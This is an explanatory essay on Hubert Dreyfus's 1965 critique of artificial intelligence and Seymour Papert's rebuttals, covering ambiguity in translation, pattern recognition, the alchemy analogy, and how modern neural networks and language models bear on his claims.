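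Dreyfus's own example is the phrase "stand near me". Said to a child in a crowd, it may mean "press up against me". Said to a fellow scientist at Los Alamos, where the United States developed the atomic bomb, it may mean "stand one mile away". Even in context, the phrase does not specify an exact distance, but the listener understands it well enough to do what the speaker wants. In his account, people's goals guide this ambiguity tolerance, which also depends on the two abilities he had found in chess and problem solving: fringe consciousness, which supplies the cues, and insight, which discards the irrelevant interpretations.

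Bar-Hillel had shown that a reader needs knowledge that is not in the text. With the example "Stand near me", Dreyfus adds that the purpose of an utterance helps determine how exact it has to be. But this does not show that a program cannot do the same. A program could use the situation to estimate a range of suitable distances without settling on a number of inches. Dreyfus assumes that because each step of a program is exact, whatever the program represents must be exact too.

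Dreyfus also does not think that a machine could learn to tolerate ambiguity. The most successful language-learning program he knew of was Edward Feigenbaum's EPAM, which learned to associate pairs of nonsense syllables such as "DAX" and "JIR". Dreyfus reasonably objects that this is closer to a conditioned reflex than to learning a language. If an adult points at a table and says "brown", a child who does not yet speak cannot tell whether the word means the colour, the shape, the size or the table itself. Following Wittgenstein, Dreyfus says that the child can work it out only by sharing some of the adult's interests and activities. Learning a language therefore already requires the human abilities that programs lack.

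### Two equations

Dreyfus also tries to show that a program that gave every word an exact meaning would contradict itself. A word's meaning depends on its context, but the context consists of other words, whose meanings depend in turn on that word. People can leave all these meanings slightly open. A computer has to remove the ambiguity, he says, so "every word must be made determinate before any word can be made determinate".

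Papert answers with two equations:

x + y = 101  
x − y = 99

By Dreyfus's reasoning nobody could solve the equations, because finding x requires y and finding y requires x. But adding them gives 2x = 200, so x is 100 and y is 1, and neither value has to be known first. Papert thinks Dreyfus confuses two senses of "determinate". As a symbol in a program, x is definite from the start, though its value may be open. Programmers relied on this every day. An assembler, which turns a programmer's instructions into the numerical code that a computer runs, often reads the instructions twice so that it can process a name before determining what the name refers to.

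The chess version of the circle, about defining "danger", also fails, because a program can work with a rough measure of it. As Papert notes, this is the kind of partial precision that Dreyfus says a digital computer lacks "by definition".

This resolves the circularity, but language is harder than the equations suggest. The equations are already written down and have exactly one solution. In 1968 nobody could write down relations that connected "box", "in" and "pen" and also covered the next sentence. Papert mentions Daniel Bobrow's program, which solved algebra problems in English, such as puzzles about Jane's and Mary's ages. It could interpret the sentences because it treated every story as a description of an equation, which few stories are. Papert admits that resolving ambiguity was "a serious problem" for programs that dealt with speech, images or text, but complains that Dreyfus had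 not identified what made it serious.

### The print reader

Dreyfus leaves pattern recognition until last because he thinks the other areas depend on it. A chess player has to recognise a promising position, and a translator has to recognise a familiar use of a word. Some programs already recognised certain patterns well. One, written by a group at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, transcribed hand-sent Morse code, and others could learn to recognise hand-printed letters of various sizes and at various angles. But Oliver Selfridge and Ulric Neisser, whose survey of the field Dreyfus quotes, complained that programmers still had to supply the features a program used to tell patterns apart. "No current program can generate test features of its own", they wrote, and until one could, artificial intelligence would "remain tainted with artifice".

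A program by Leonard Uhr and Charles Vossler was already a partial exception, since it generated its own tests, tried them out and kept the useful ones. Dreyfus accepts that this made the problem "partially soluble", though he notes that the program recognised only five letters. He then argues that finding features was never the real problem, because people do not recognise things by going through a list of features. Dreyfus was mistaken here, since the program was a very small example of the approach that eventually worked.

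Dreyfus gives the print reader as an example of a broken promise. In 1957 Erwin Reifler, a translation researcher, expected that within about two years a device would read a whole page at a glance. In 1959 Bar-Hillel reported that the best estimates he knew of put such a device five years away. In 1963 Oettinger still expected machines to read only very uniform material, such as ordinary typewriting. Dreyfus remarks that in the meantime the flight to the moon had gone from science fiction to a project well under way.

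Papert replies that a print reader was so straightforward in principle that it hardly counted as AI. He says the difficulty was to make one that read more cheaply than a human typist, and that by 1968 several dozen kinds were on sale. He adds that the moon project had about 10,000 times the research budget. This fairly answers the comparison with the moon, but cost was probably not the only difficulty. Oettinger reports that typing a text into a computer cost considerably more per word than the computer's own work on it, so even a fairly expensive reader would have been worth having. He also describes a technical restriction to uniform layouts and typefaces, and Papert does not say whether the machines on sale in 1968 had overcome it.

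### Family resemblance and the typical Cézanne

Dreyfus begins with distorted patterns to show that recognition is more than checking features. Early programs adjusted a figure to a standard size and position and compared it with stored templates, whereas people recognise a crooked letter while still seeing that it is crooked. He then turns to patients with brain injuries studied by the German researchers Adhémar Gelb and Kurt Goldstein. A typical patient could recognise a triangle only by counting its sides and reasoning that a triangle has three. Dreyfus says that these patients, who could not cope with everyday life, recognised things the way a digital computer does.

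In harder cases the features cannot even be separated. The look of someone's eyes may depend so much on the rest of the face that nobody would recognise it if they saw only the eyes through a slit. Some things also belong together without having any one feature in common, which Wittgenstein called family resemblance. One member of a family may share a nose with a second, who shares a way of walking with a third. He compared this to a thread, which gets its strength from many overlapping fibres rather than from one fibre running its whole length.

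Dreyfus says that people recognise such cases by comparing them with a typical one. Someone identifies an unfamiliar painting as a Cézanne by thinking of a typical Cézanne and, if the painting is unusual, of others that lie between the two. He calls this perspicuous grouping. It combines sensitivity to context with fringe consciousness, because the viewer does not list the cues, and insight, because the typical case brings out what is essential. He argues that a list of traits could never replace it, since someone could always invent a new member of the family whose traits are similar but not identical to those on the list.

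Papert concentrates on the word "exactly". He asks whether two brothers with their father's big nose share a trait only if their noses are equally big. If so, he argues, even two views of the same person have no trait in common, and no program, however crude, requires such an exact match. If rough similarity is enough, a program can measure it. He also sees no reason why a program could not use intermediate cases. Thomas Evans had written a program that solved geometric analogy puzzles by finding the changes that turn one figure into another, and Papert suggests extending the idea to faces.

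Papert admits that no existing program could do what Dreyfus described. Programs that measured the distance between the eyes or the length of the nose in a photograph were not good enough to identify a wanted criminal, partly because they missed depth, such as a protruding chin. But he also replies with the example of a machine that sorts cubes into two stacks. An observer who cannot see its program would easily find rough descriptions of its rule, but might never discover exactly how it decides, and might conclude that "computers cannot be simulated by programs". By the same reasoning, nobody can state how people recognise a game or a Cézanne, but this does not show that a program could not do it. This is Papert's best answer to Dreyfus on recognition, and it fits today's neural networks better than it fitted most programs of 1968.

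### Two illusions

Dreyfus thought visual illusions showed the difference between human and machine perception especially clearly. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the short slanting strokes at their ends. He says the strokes affect how the lines look without the viewer explicitly considering them. A machine scanning the figure point by point, he writes, "will simply perceive the lines as equal, with no suspicion of illusion". The Necker cube is an outline drawing of a transparent cube that seems to face first one way and then the other. Dreyfus says a machine could work out that the drawing fits two cubes but could not see it as one and then the other, because every point would be equally explicit to it and it could not put some parts in the background.

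Papert calls the first of these "the funniest example" and says that some real programs were subject to an illusion in the same direction as the human one. To find a line, a program has to examine the points on it and the space around it, and whatever is in that space can affect the result. Papert does not name the programs or claim that the human illusion has the same cause.

Papert's reply about the cube is less complete. Adolfo Guzman's program worked out which surfaces in a line drawing of piled blocks belonged to which block. It relied on local clues, such as T-shaped junctions where one edge runs into another. Each clue was ambiguous, but together they often settled the interpretation. Papert says that someone could "very trivially" use this program to do what Dreyfus thought impossible, but he does not report that anyone had. He is right in principle, because a program can record which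 corners of the cube are nearer, then reverse them to get the other cube. The machine would not experience the cube flipping, but Dreyfus had set out to discuss what computers could do.

### Features from data

The restriction that Selfridge and Neisser described no longer holds. In 2012 a neural network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won a competition to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. They trained it on about 1.2 million labelled photographs. After the network guessed the label for each one, the training procedure slightly adjusted millions of numerical settings to make the correct label more likely. The network developed its own features this way, from simple edges to complicated textures and shapes. Phones now use similar methods to recognise their owners' faces. Schuering and Schmid wrote in *What Can Computers Do Now?* (2024) that deep learning, which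 trains networks of many layers, had solved image and text processing tasks at human level.

Translation changed in a similar way. *Machine Translation* (Centrone, Perini Brogi and Reifberger, 2024) follows one example through seventy years of methods: "He saw her duck. She was afraid of the football hitting her." A system with hand-written rules that takes one sentence at a time may well translate "duck" as the bird, giving *Il a vu son canard*. A statistical system, trained on texts that people have translated, can learn that "duck" near "football" is more likely to mean lowering one's head.

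Large language models represent each word by a long list of numbers. At each layer of the network, they calculate how much every other word matters to it and adjust its numbers accordingly. In models that read the whole passage before translating, "duck" and "football" affect each other, so neither needs a final meaning first. This is much as in Papert's equations, except that the network learns the relations from text instead of people writing them down. Today's models have no trouble with the duck, toy box or inkstand examples, and they usually translate ordinary prose between widely used languages fluently and accurately. They still make mistakes, particularly in languages with little text to learn from.

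This refutes Bar-Hillel's claim that no imaginable program could interpret "pen", and Dreyfus's claim that significant progress would require a machine that was not a digital computer. (Whether a neural network running on digital chips counts as a different kind of computer is a separate question.) It also counts against Dreyfus's view of learning, because a language model learned to use "brown" correctly from the ways people use the word in writing, without sharing a child's activities or watching an adult point at a table.

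Centrone and colleagues are more cautious, saying that the models' performance calls Dreyfus's criticism into question "at least from a purely behaviourist perspective", which judges a system only by what it does. But Dreyfus himself took that perspective when he asked whether computers could read sentences and recognise patterns. He was right that lists of traits and hand-written rules would not be enough, and researchers made their largest gains after they stopped relying on them.

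One part of Dreyfus's objection still applies in a weaker form. Schuering and Schmid point out that people select the data and often label it, so human judgments about what matters shape the system before it learns anything. People chose the categories for the photographs in the 2012 competition, and a language model learns from text that people wrote for their own purposes, so learning from data partly avoids the question of how a machine could discover what matters without human help. But children also learn which distinctions matter from the people around them, and Dreyfus thought they could not learn a language in any other way.

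## Why Dreyfus expected a lasting limit, and the comparison with alchemy

The failures that Dreyfus describes in chess, logic and translation did not discourage researchers, who expected to overcome them with better heuristics and faster machines. He thinks they were confident because they took it for granted that people, like digital computers, think in separate steps. On that view, the brain already runs something like a program for chess and another for English, and researchers only have to discover those programs.

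### The associationist assumption

The associationist assumption, as Dreyfus calls it, is the belief that all thinking consists of simple, determinate, separate operations. He traces it from the Roman poet Lucretius through René Descartes and David Hume to the stimulus-response psychology of the nineteenth century, and says that AI had given it "a second wind". Newell, Shaw and Simon had written that brains and computers were both general-purpose devices for manipulating symbols. Dreyfus complains that they never considered alternatives, such as a brain that works more like a network of electrical resistors. Current flows through all branches of such a network at once, so the network can solve a shortest-path problem without trying the routes one by one.

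Dreyfus first attacks the evidence. Newell and Simon had found five mismatches between a person's protocol and the machine trace of GPS, and Dreyfus remarks that Galileo could not have presented a law of falling bodies that held for all but five objects. When the trace contained steps the person had not reported, researchers could suppose the person had taken them unconsciously. Dreyfus accepts this as a working hypothesis, since scientists may start with the simplest one. But Newell and Simon later announced "a growing body of evidence" that the brain's elementary processes closely resemble a computer's, and as far as he could see, this evidence was the programs themselves. The programs match human thinking only if one already assumes that people take the unreported steps and that the mismatches are accidents.

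Dreyfus is right about the unreported steps, because if researchers can always add unconscious steps to a person's thinking, no protocol will count against the program. But the mismatches are weaker evidence than he suggests. GPS reproduced much of what the person did, which is some evidence in its favor, and a mismatch counts against GPS rather than against every possible program that works in steps.

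Dreyfus's second attack is on Edward Feigenbaum's argument from the generality of computers. Feigenbaum, who wrote the nonsense-syllable program EPAM, argued that human thinking is information processing, that these processes are "perfectly explicable", and that digital computers can therefore carry them out, because they are general information-processing devices. Dreyfus replies that a computer is general only in that it can carry out any process someone has specified completely and unambiguously, and that whether anyone can specify human thinking this way is the point in dispute. He adds that brain research no longer supported the popular comparison between neurons and on-off switches. The physiologist Theodore Bullock had reported that the junctions between neurons add up incoming signals in a graded way before any impulse starts, so that a typical junction resembles "a complex analog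 device".

### A solution reaching equilibrium

Dreyfus then makes a better case for his opponents than Feigenbaum had. The brain presumably obeys the laws of physics and chemistry. Equations describe those laws, and a digital computer can solve equations. Given enough memory and time, a digital computer could therefore simulate a brain and produce the same behaviour. Dreyfus accepts this. (In a footnote he mentions that the body may also be essential to intelligence, as the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty had suggested, but he does not defend the idea in this paper.)

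Dreyfus denies that any of this supports the associationist assumption. He imagines an analogue computer made of ion solutions, whose electrical properties change with their concentration, and supposes that it responds to the Müller-Lyer illusion as people do. The solution reaches equilibrium in moments. A digital computer could calculate the same result by breaking the equations into small steps, but this might take centuries. Nobody would conclude that the solution had gone through those steps very quickly or used a heuristic to skip most of them. Similarly, a weather program advances in steps of several minutes, although the weather itself changes continuously.

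Dreyfus also points out that the digital computer would be processing different information from the person. Its numbers would describe chemical properties, while the person is looking at two lines. Similarly, a chess player reports noticing a rook, not differential equations. So even a perfect simulation of the brain would not be the kind of psychological theory Newell and Simon wanted.

This matters less to researchers who only want a machine to produce intelligent results. To them, Dreyfus makes the practical objections that nobody knew the equations for the brain and that solving those for "the simplest reaction would take a prohibitive amount of time". He gives no calculation to support the second objection, but it was reasonable for the computers of 1965.

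The concession limits what the rest of the paper can show. In its third part, Dreyfus argues that, "near or far off", there is a boundary that digital computers cannot cross, because some information is inaccessible to a mechanical system. He gives three arguments: the facts that might matter are endless, people's needs become definite only as they act on them, and the meanings of words depend on one another. But a simulated brain would deal with facts, needs and words as well as a real one does. If the concession is true, the three arguments can at most establish a limit for programs that work with explicit facts and rules. Dreyfus writes as if a programmer could only write such rules or solve the equations of brain chemistry. He finds both hopeless, but he does not rule out anything in between.

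### The four areas

Paul Armer, who had brought Dreyfus to RAND, described intelligence as a continuum along which machines could advance. Dreyfus thinks this picture misled people into expecting methods that worked on easy tasks to work on hard ones. He instead divides intelligent activity into four areas.

| Area | Examples | How people learn it | Dreyfus's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Associationistic | Memorising nonsense syllables; word-by-word translation | By repetition | Programmable |
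| II. Non-formal | Riddles; everyday language; recognising distorted patterns | From examples | Intractable |
| III. Simple formal | Nim; tic-tac-toe; checkers; Wang's logic proofs | By rule | Programmable |
| IV. Complex formal | Chess; go; complicated combinatorial problems | By rule and practice | Programmable only to a small extent |

Dreyfus places chess in Area IV because its rules are explicit, as in Area III, but it has too many possibilities to list. Programmers then borrow methods that people use in Area II, such as judging a position as a whole. He thinks these methods work only for someone with the human abilities that go with them.

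Papert criticizes the distinction between Areas III and IV. Dreyfus describes the problems in Area III as "completely calculable", but nobody in the 1960s could calculate checkers to the end, and the method that could in theory do so would also work for chess. Dreyfus had qualified his claim by saying that checkers was calculable "at least sufficiently" to do without heuristics that prune the search tree. Papert also says that the failure of exhaustive search does not prove that chess has no quicker exact method. That is a mathematical question, and he classes anyone who tries to settle it by philosophy with the "circle-squarers and inventors of perpetual motion machines".

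Nim is an example of a game with such a method. Two players take turns removing any number of matches from one row, and whoever takes the last match wins. Martin and Williams describe Nimrod, a computer shown at the 1951 Festival of Britain, which played nim without searching through moves. Suppose the rows contain 3, 4 and 5 matches, or 011, 100 and 101 in binary. The first and last columns each contain two 1s, but the middle column contains only one. The first player wins by making the number of 1s in every column even, here by taking two matches from the row of three, which leaves 001, 100 and 101. Any reply makes the number in at least one column odd, and the first player can always make them all even again, until no matches are left.

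Martin and Williams reconstruct Dreyfus's case against computer chess as a process of elimination. In their version, he argues that a machine cannot trace the whole search tree, that chess has no shortcut like the one for nim, and that heuristics cannot capture what experts know, so chess is not computable in practice. This argument works only if the list of options is complete, and Dreyfus's list omits Deep Blue's stored games and AlphaZero's self-taught judgement.

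Dreyfus's verdict on Area II has aged worst. He names a suitable kind of program for each of the other areas but lists "None" for Area II. Language models now answer riddles and hold conversations, and neural networks recognise distorted patterns. Dreyfus made the important observation that people learn to do these things from examples and not from rules, but he did not consider that a digital computer might do the same.

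### People and computers together

Until a different kind of machine existed, Dreyfus wanted people and digital computers to share the work. People would supply fringe consciousness and tolerance of ambiguity, and computers fast, accurate calculation. A chess player who could ask a machine "to count out alternatives once he had zeroed in" would be a formidable opponent. In problem solving, a person would structure the problem and a machine would work out the details. A translator could use a mechanical dictionary. Dreyfus credited Bar-Hillel, Oettinger and the engineer John Pierce with proposing similar partnerships.

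This was sensible advice for 1965. Kasparov tried something close to the chess version in 1998, when he played a match against Veselin Topalov in which both could consult a computer. For some years a human with a computer was probably stronger than any program playing alone, but today's programs gain little from a human partner.

Martin and Williams describe tools like ChatGPT as the machine parts of "extended-mind cyborgs", in which people write the texts that a model learns from and the requests it responds to. Dreyfus also envisaged a partnership, but he expected the person to decide what was worth looking at and the machine to do the counting. A language model often makes that first choice itself, drawing on what people have written.

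### Quicksilver, gold and the moon

Dreyfus saves the comparison in his title for the last three pages. Alchemists distilled mercury from what looked like dirt. This success encouraged them to spend several hundred years trying to turn lead into gold, and they refused to believe that this was chemically impossible. The mercury stands for AI's early programs, and the gold for human-level intelligence. Dreyfus writes that an alchemist would have thought a critic petty for pointing out that the alchemist had since made many beautifully coloured solutions "but not a speck of gold".

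He also parodies Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, the editors of *Computers and Thought*, a 1963 anthology of AI research. They admitted that existing programs were at the low end of Armer's continuum, but saw no reason to suppose that machines would never reach human intelligence, because nobody had produced evidence, argument or proof of an insurmountable hurdle. Dreyfus rewrites the passage for an alchemist, almost word for word. The continuum becomes one of substances, which he credits to the alchemist and physician Paracelsus, and the goal of human intelligence becomes the philosopher's stone. (He calls this a "fifteenth-century version", though Paracelsus was born in 1493.) The parody works as a reply to Feigenbaum and Feldman, since the lack of a proof that something is impossible is a poor reason to expect it to happen, but the parody gives no reason to expect failure either.

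The second comparison is with someone trying to reach the moon by climbing a tree. The climber makes steady progress and would call anyone who shook the tree and shouted "Come down!" reactionary. But a person who came down and discovered fire and the wheel would do more to get people to the moon.

Dreyfus accepts that people can reach the moon and make gold. He writes that by 1965 they had touched the moon and made gold from lead, "but only after we abandoned work on the alchemic level" and reached the level of chemistry or of the atomic nucleus. (In 1941 physicists had made radioactive gold by bombarding mercury, a metal alchemists also used, with neutrons.) He objects that AI researchers were working at the wrong level, that of explicit steps and symbols. He wanted them to study the human abilities their programs lacked and, in the long run, to develop "non-digital automata" that had those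 abilities.

The comparison with alchemy explains Dreyfus's position better than it supports it. Chemists know that alchemy failed because chemical reactions do not change the number of protons in an atom's nucleus, which determines whether the atom is gold. To show a similar limit for digital computers, Dreyfus has only his three arguments about information, and his own concession undermines them as arguments about every possible program. He also relies on the claim that progress had stalled. He admits that nobody can refute a researcher who insists on carrying on, and asks readers to look instead "at the promises and the results".

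### Had the field stalled?

Papert denies that progress had stalled after the early successes, and he thinks the whole paper depends on that claim. Most of the programs Dreyfus discusses come from the 1963 anthology, which reported some of the earliest work in the field. A reader who looks mainly at first attempts will see early success followed by nothing. Papert thinks Dreyfus needed at least to examine the work done since 1960 and show that it was worthless. This is a serious criticism, though the anthology was only two years old when the RAND paper appeared, and Dreyfus does cite a few later reports and a recent chess program by Burton Bloom at MIT. Some of Papert's best evidence of progress, including the program that beat Dreyfus at chess, dates from after 1965.

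Papert also argues that a maturing field can look stalled to outsiders. The pioneers of aviation built and flew whole aeroplanes, whereas later advances came from metallurgists and mathematicians who could not have built one. The Wright brothers' first flight lasted twelve seconds, but its length did not show one of their main contributions, which was to give up on an inherently stable aircraft and build one that the pilot could control. Papert says that Greenblatt's chess program was similarly important because he had designed it so that programmers could easily understand and change it. This is plausible, but researchers in a field that really had stalled could also describe its unsolved problems as signs of maturity, and Papert gives no test for telling a stalled field from a maturing one.

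His most useful reply is a distinction between four kinds of barrier:

- **Turing Barriers** are things that no finite machine can do. For example, no program can decide, for every formula of standard predicate logic, whether it is provable.
- **Theory Barriers** come from what researchers do not yet know.
- **Economic Barriers** come from a lack of money, for instance for a hundred years of one programmer's work or a memory of a billion bits.
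- **People Barriers** come from a shortage of talented researchers.

Papert thought that intelligence depends on a large amount of knowledge, so he expected the main obstacles to be shortages of money and people. The experiments Dreyfus discusses took less programming than creating an ordinary new programming language, and their failures were weak evidence of what a much bigger effort could do. A billion bits is about 125 megabytes, a small fraction of a current phone's memory.

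Papert says that "Dreyfusians" see a Turing Barrier. Stager and Martinez, in *Why Is A 60-Year-Old AI Argument Suddenly Everywhere?*, agree, and say that Dreyfus repeatedly mistook the limits of current knowledge for permanent ones. This fairly describes his verdict on Area II, but it leaves out his concession about simulating the brain, which amounts to admitting that there is no Turing Barrier.

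Papert also made a mistake here. He placed "romantic" researchers, who expected intelligence to emerge from randomly connected or self-organising machines, at the opposite extreme from Dreyfus. Today's neural networks usually start from random settings and adjust themselves in training. But they also needed enormous amounts of computing power and data, which fits Papert's view that a truly intelligent system would have to be large.

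### Neural networks on digital computers

Dreyfus took his idea of a better machine from Claude Shannon, who had suggested that translation and pattern recognition might need a new type of computer. Its individual components would not carry out simple, easily described functions, and it would work naturally with "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities". This is a good description of a neural network, but Dreyfus assumed this description ruled out existing hardware. He wrote that machines able to handle the activities in Area II "could not be digital computers".

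Frank Rosenblatt had been training such networks since the 1950s. His perceptrons were simple neural networks that learned to classify patterns. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus discussed his work in 1988 in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, which describes two rival programmes, one that manipulated symbols and one that modelled the brain. They blame the defeat of the second partly on Papert. In a 1969 book on the limits of perceptrons, he and Minsky proved that a perceptron with one layer needs an absurdly large number of components for certain tasks, such as telling whether the number of lit points in an image is odd or even. The proofs did not cover networks with more layers, but Minsky and Papert wrote that they expected extending the work to such networks to be "sterile". By 1970 the brain modellers had lost most of their funding.

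The brothers mention without objection that Rosenblatt was willing to simulate his device on a digital computer. By then Hubert had shifted his criticism from the digital computer to the belief that intelligent behaviour requires a theory of the world, made up of explicit features and rules. The brothers write that the success of networks with several layers might show that people get by without such a theory. They discuss a network by Geoffrey Hinton that learned family relationships. A few of its units roughly matched features that people use, such as generation and nationality, but most had no meaning that anyone could name.

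Later writers support this reading. In *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025), Budding explains that older expert systems, unlike neural networks, look up rules in a stored knowledge base. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) goes further and argues that separate if-then rules can never capture skills in which many quantities vary together continuously. The history of machine translation and image recognition supports Dreyfus's view on this point.

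Neural networks do not vindicate what Dreyfus wrote in 1965, because every network in wide use runs on digital chips, which add and multiply numbers in discrete steps. Even if the chip is only simulating another kind of machine, as his ion solution example might suggest, he had dismissed simulation as useless in practice, and it turned out to be the practical method. A network's units are far simpler than neurons, and training finds their settings, so it does not need the equations of brain chemistry. Dreyfus had left out this option between writing explicit rules and simulating the brain's chemistry. He had compared AI researchers to alchemists, who could not reach the atomic nucleus with their equipment, but the researchers did not need a different kind of machine.

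The success of neural networks also does not show that he was right about how people think. He had told Newell and Simon that "gross similarities of behavior" between people and computers prove nothing about the processes behind them. By the same reasoning, a network that recognises faces may not do it the way people do.

Schuering and Schmid are kinder to Dreyfus. They conclude that AI systems, including hybrids that combine neural networks with explicit rules, have "not completely disproven" him, because the systems make predictions without understanding and only imitate moral and ethical reasoning. They also admit his statements are so open-ended that they are hard to refute. Their defence mostly concerns his later books. His claims in the RAND paper about what people could program digital computers to do were specific enough to be proved wrong.

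The brothers had a further doubt about neural networks, which they thought might be getting only "a deserved chance to fail". A network has to generalise from its examples to new cases of the same type, and somebody has to decide what counts as the same type. If the designer decides this by restricting what the network can learn, the intelligence is the designer's. They suggested that, without that help, a network might generalise as people do only if it had human needs and emotions and a body that can be hurt. Language models have since learned to generalise in ways that people usually find reasonable without having such a body, though they learn from text written by people who have one.

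*The Metaphysics We Train* (2026) makes a newer version of the objection. It accepts that networks can pick out what is relevant, but says they do so by calculating dot products (multiplying two lists of numbers term by term and adding the results) and never care about what they select. That may be true, but the example of the undefended rook was about how a machine could find the relevant thing at all, and the calculation is enough for that.
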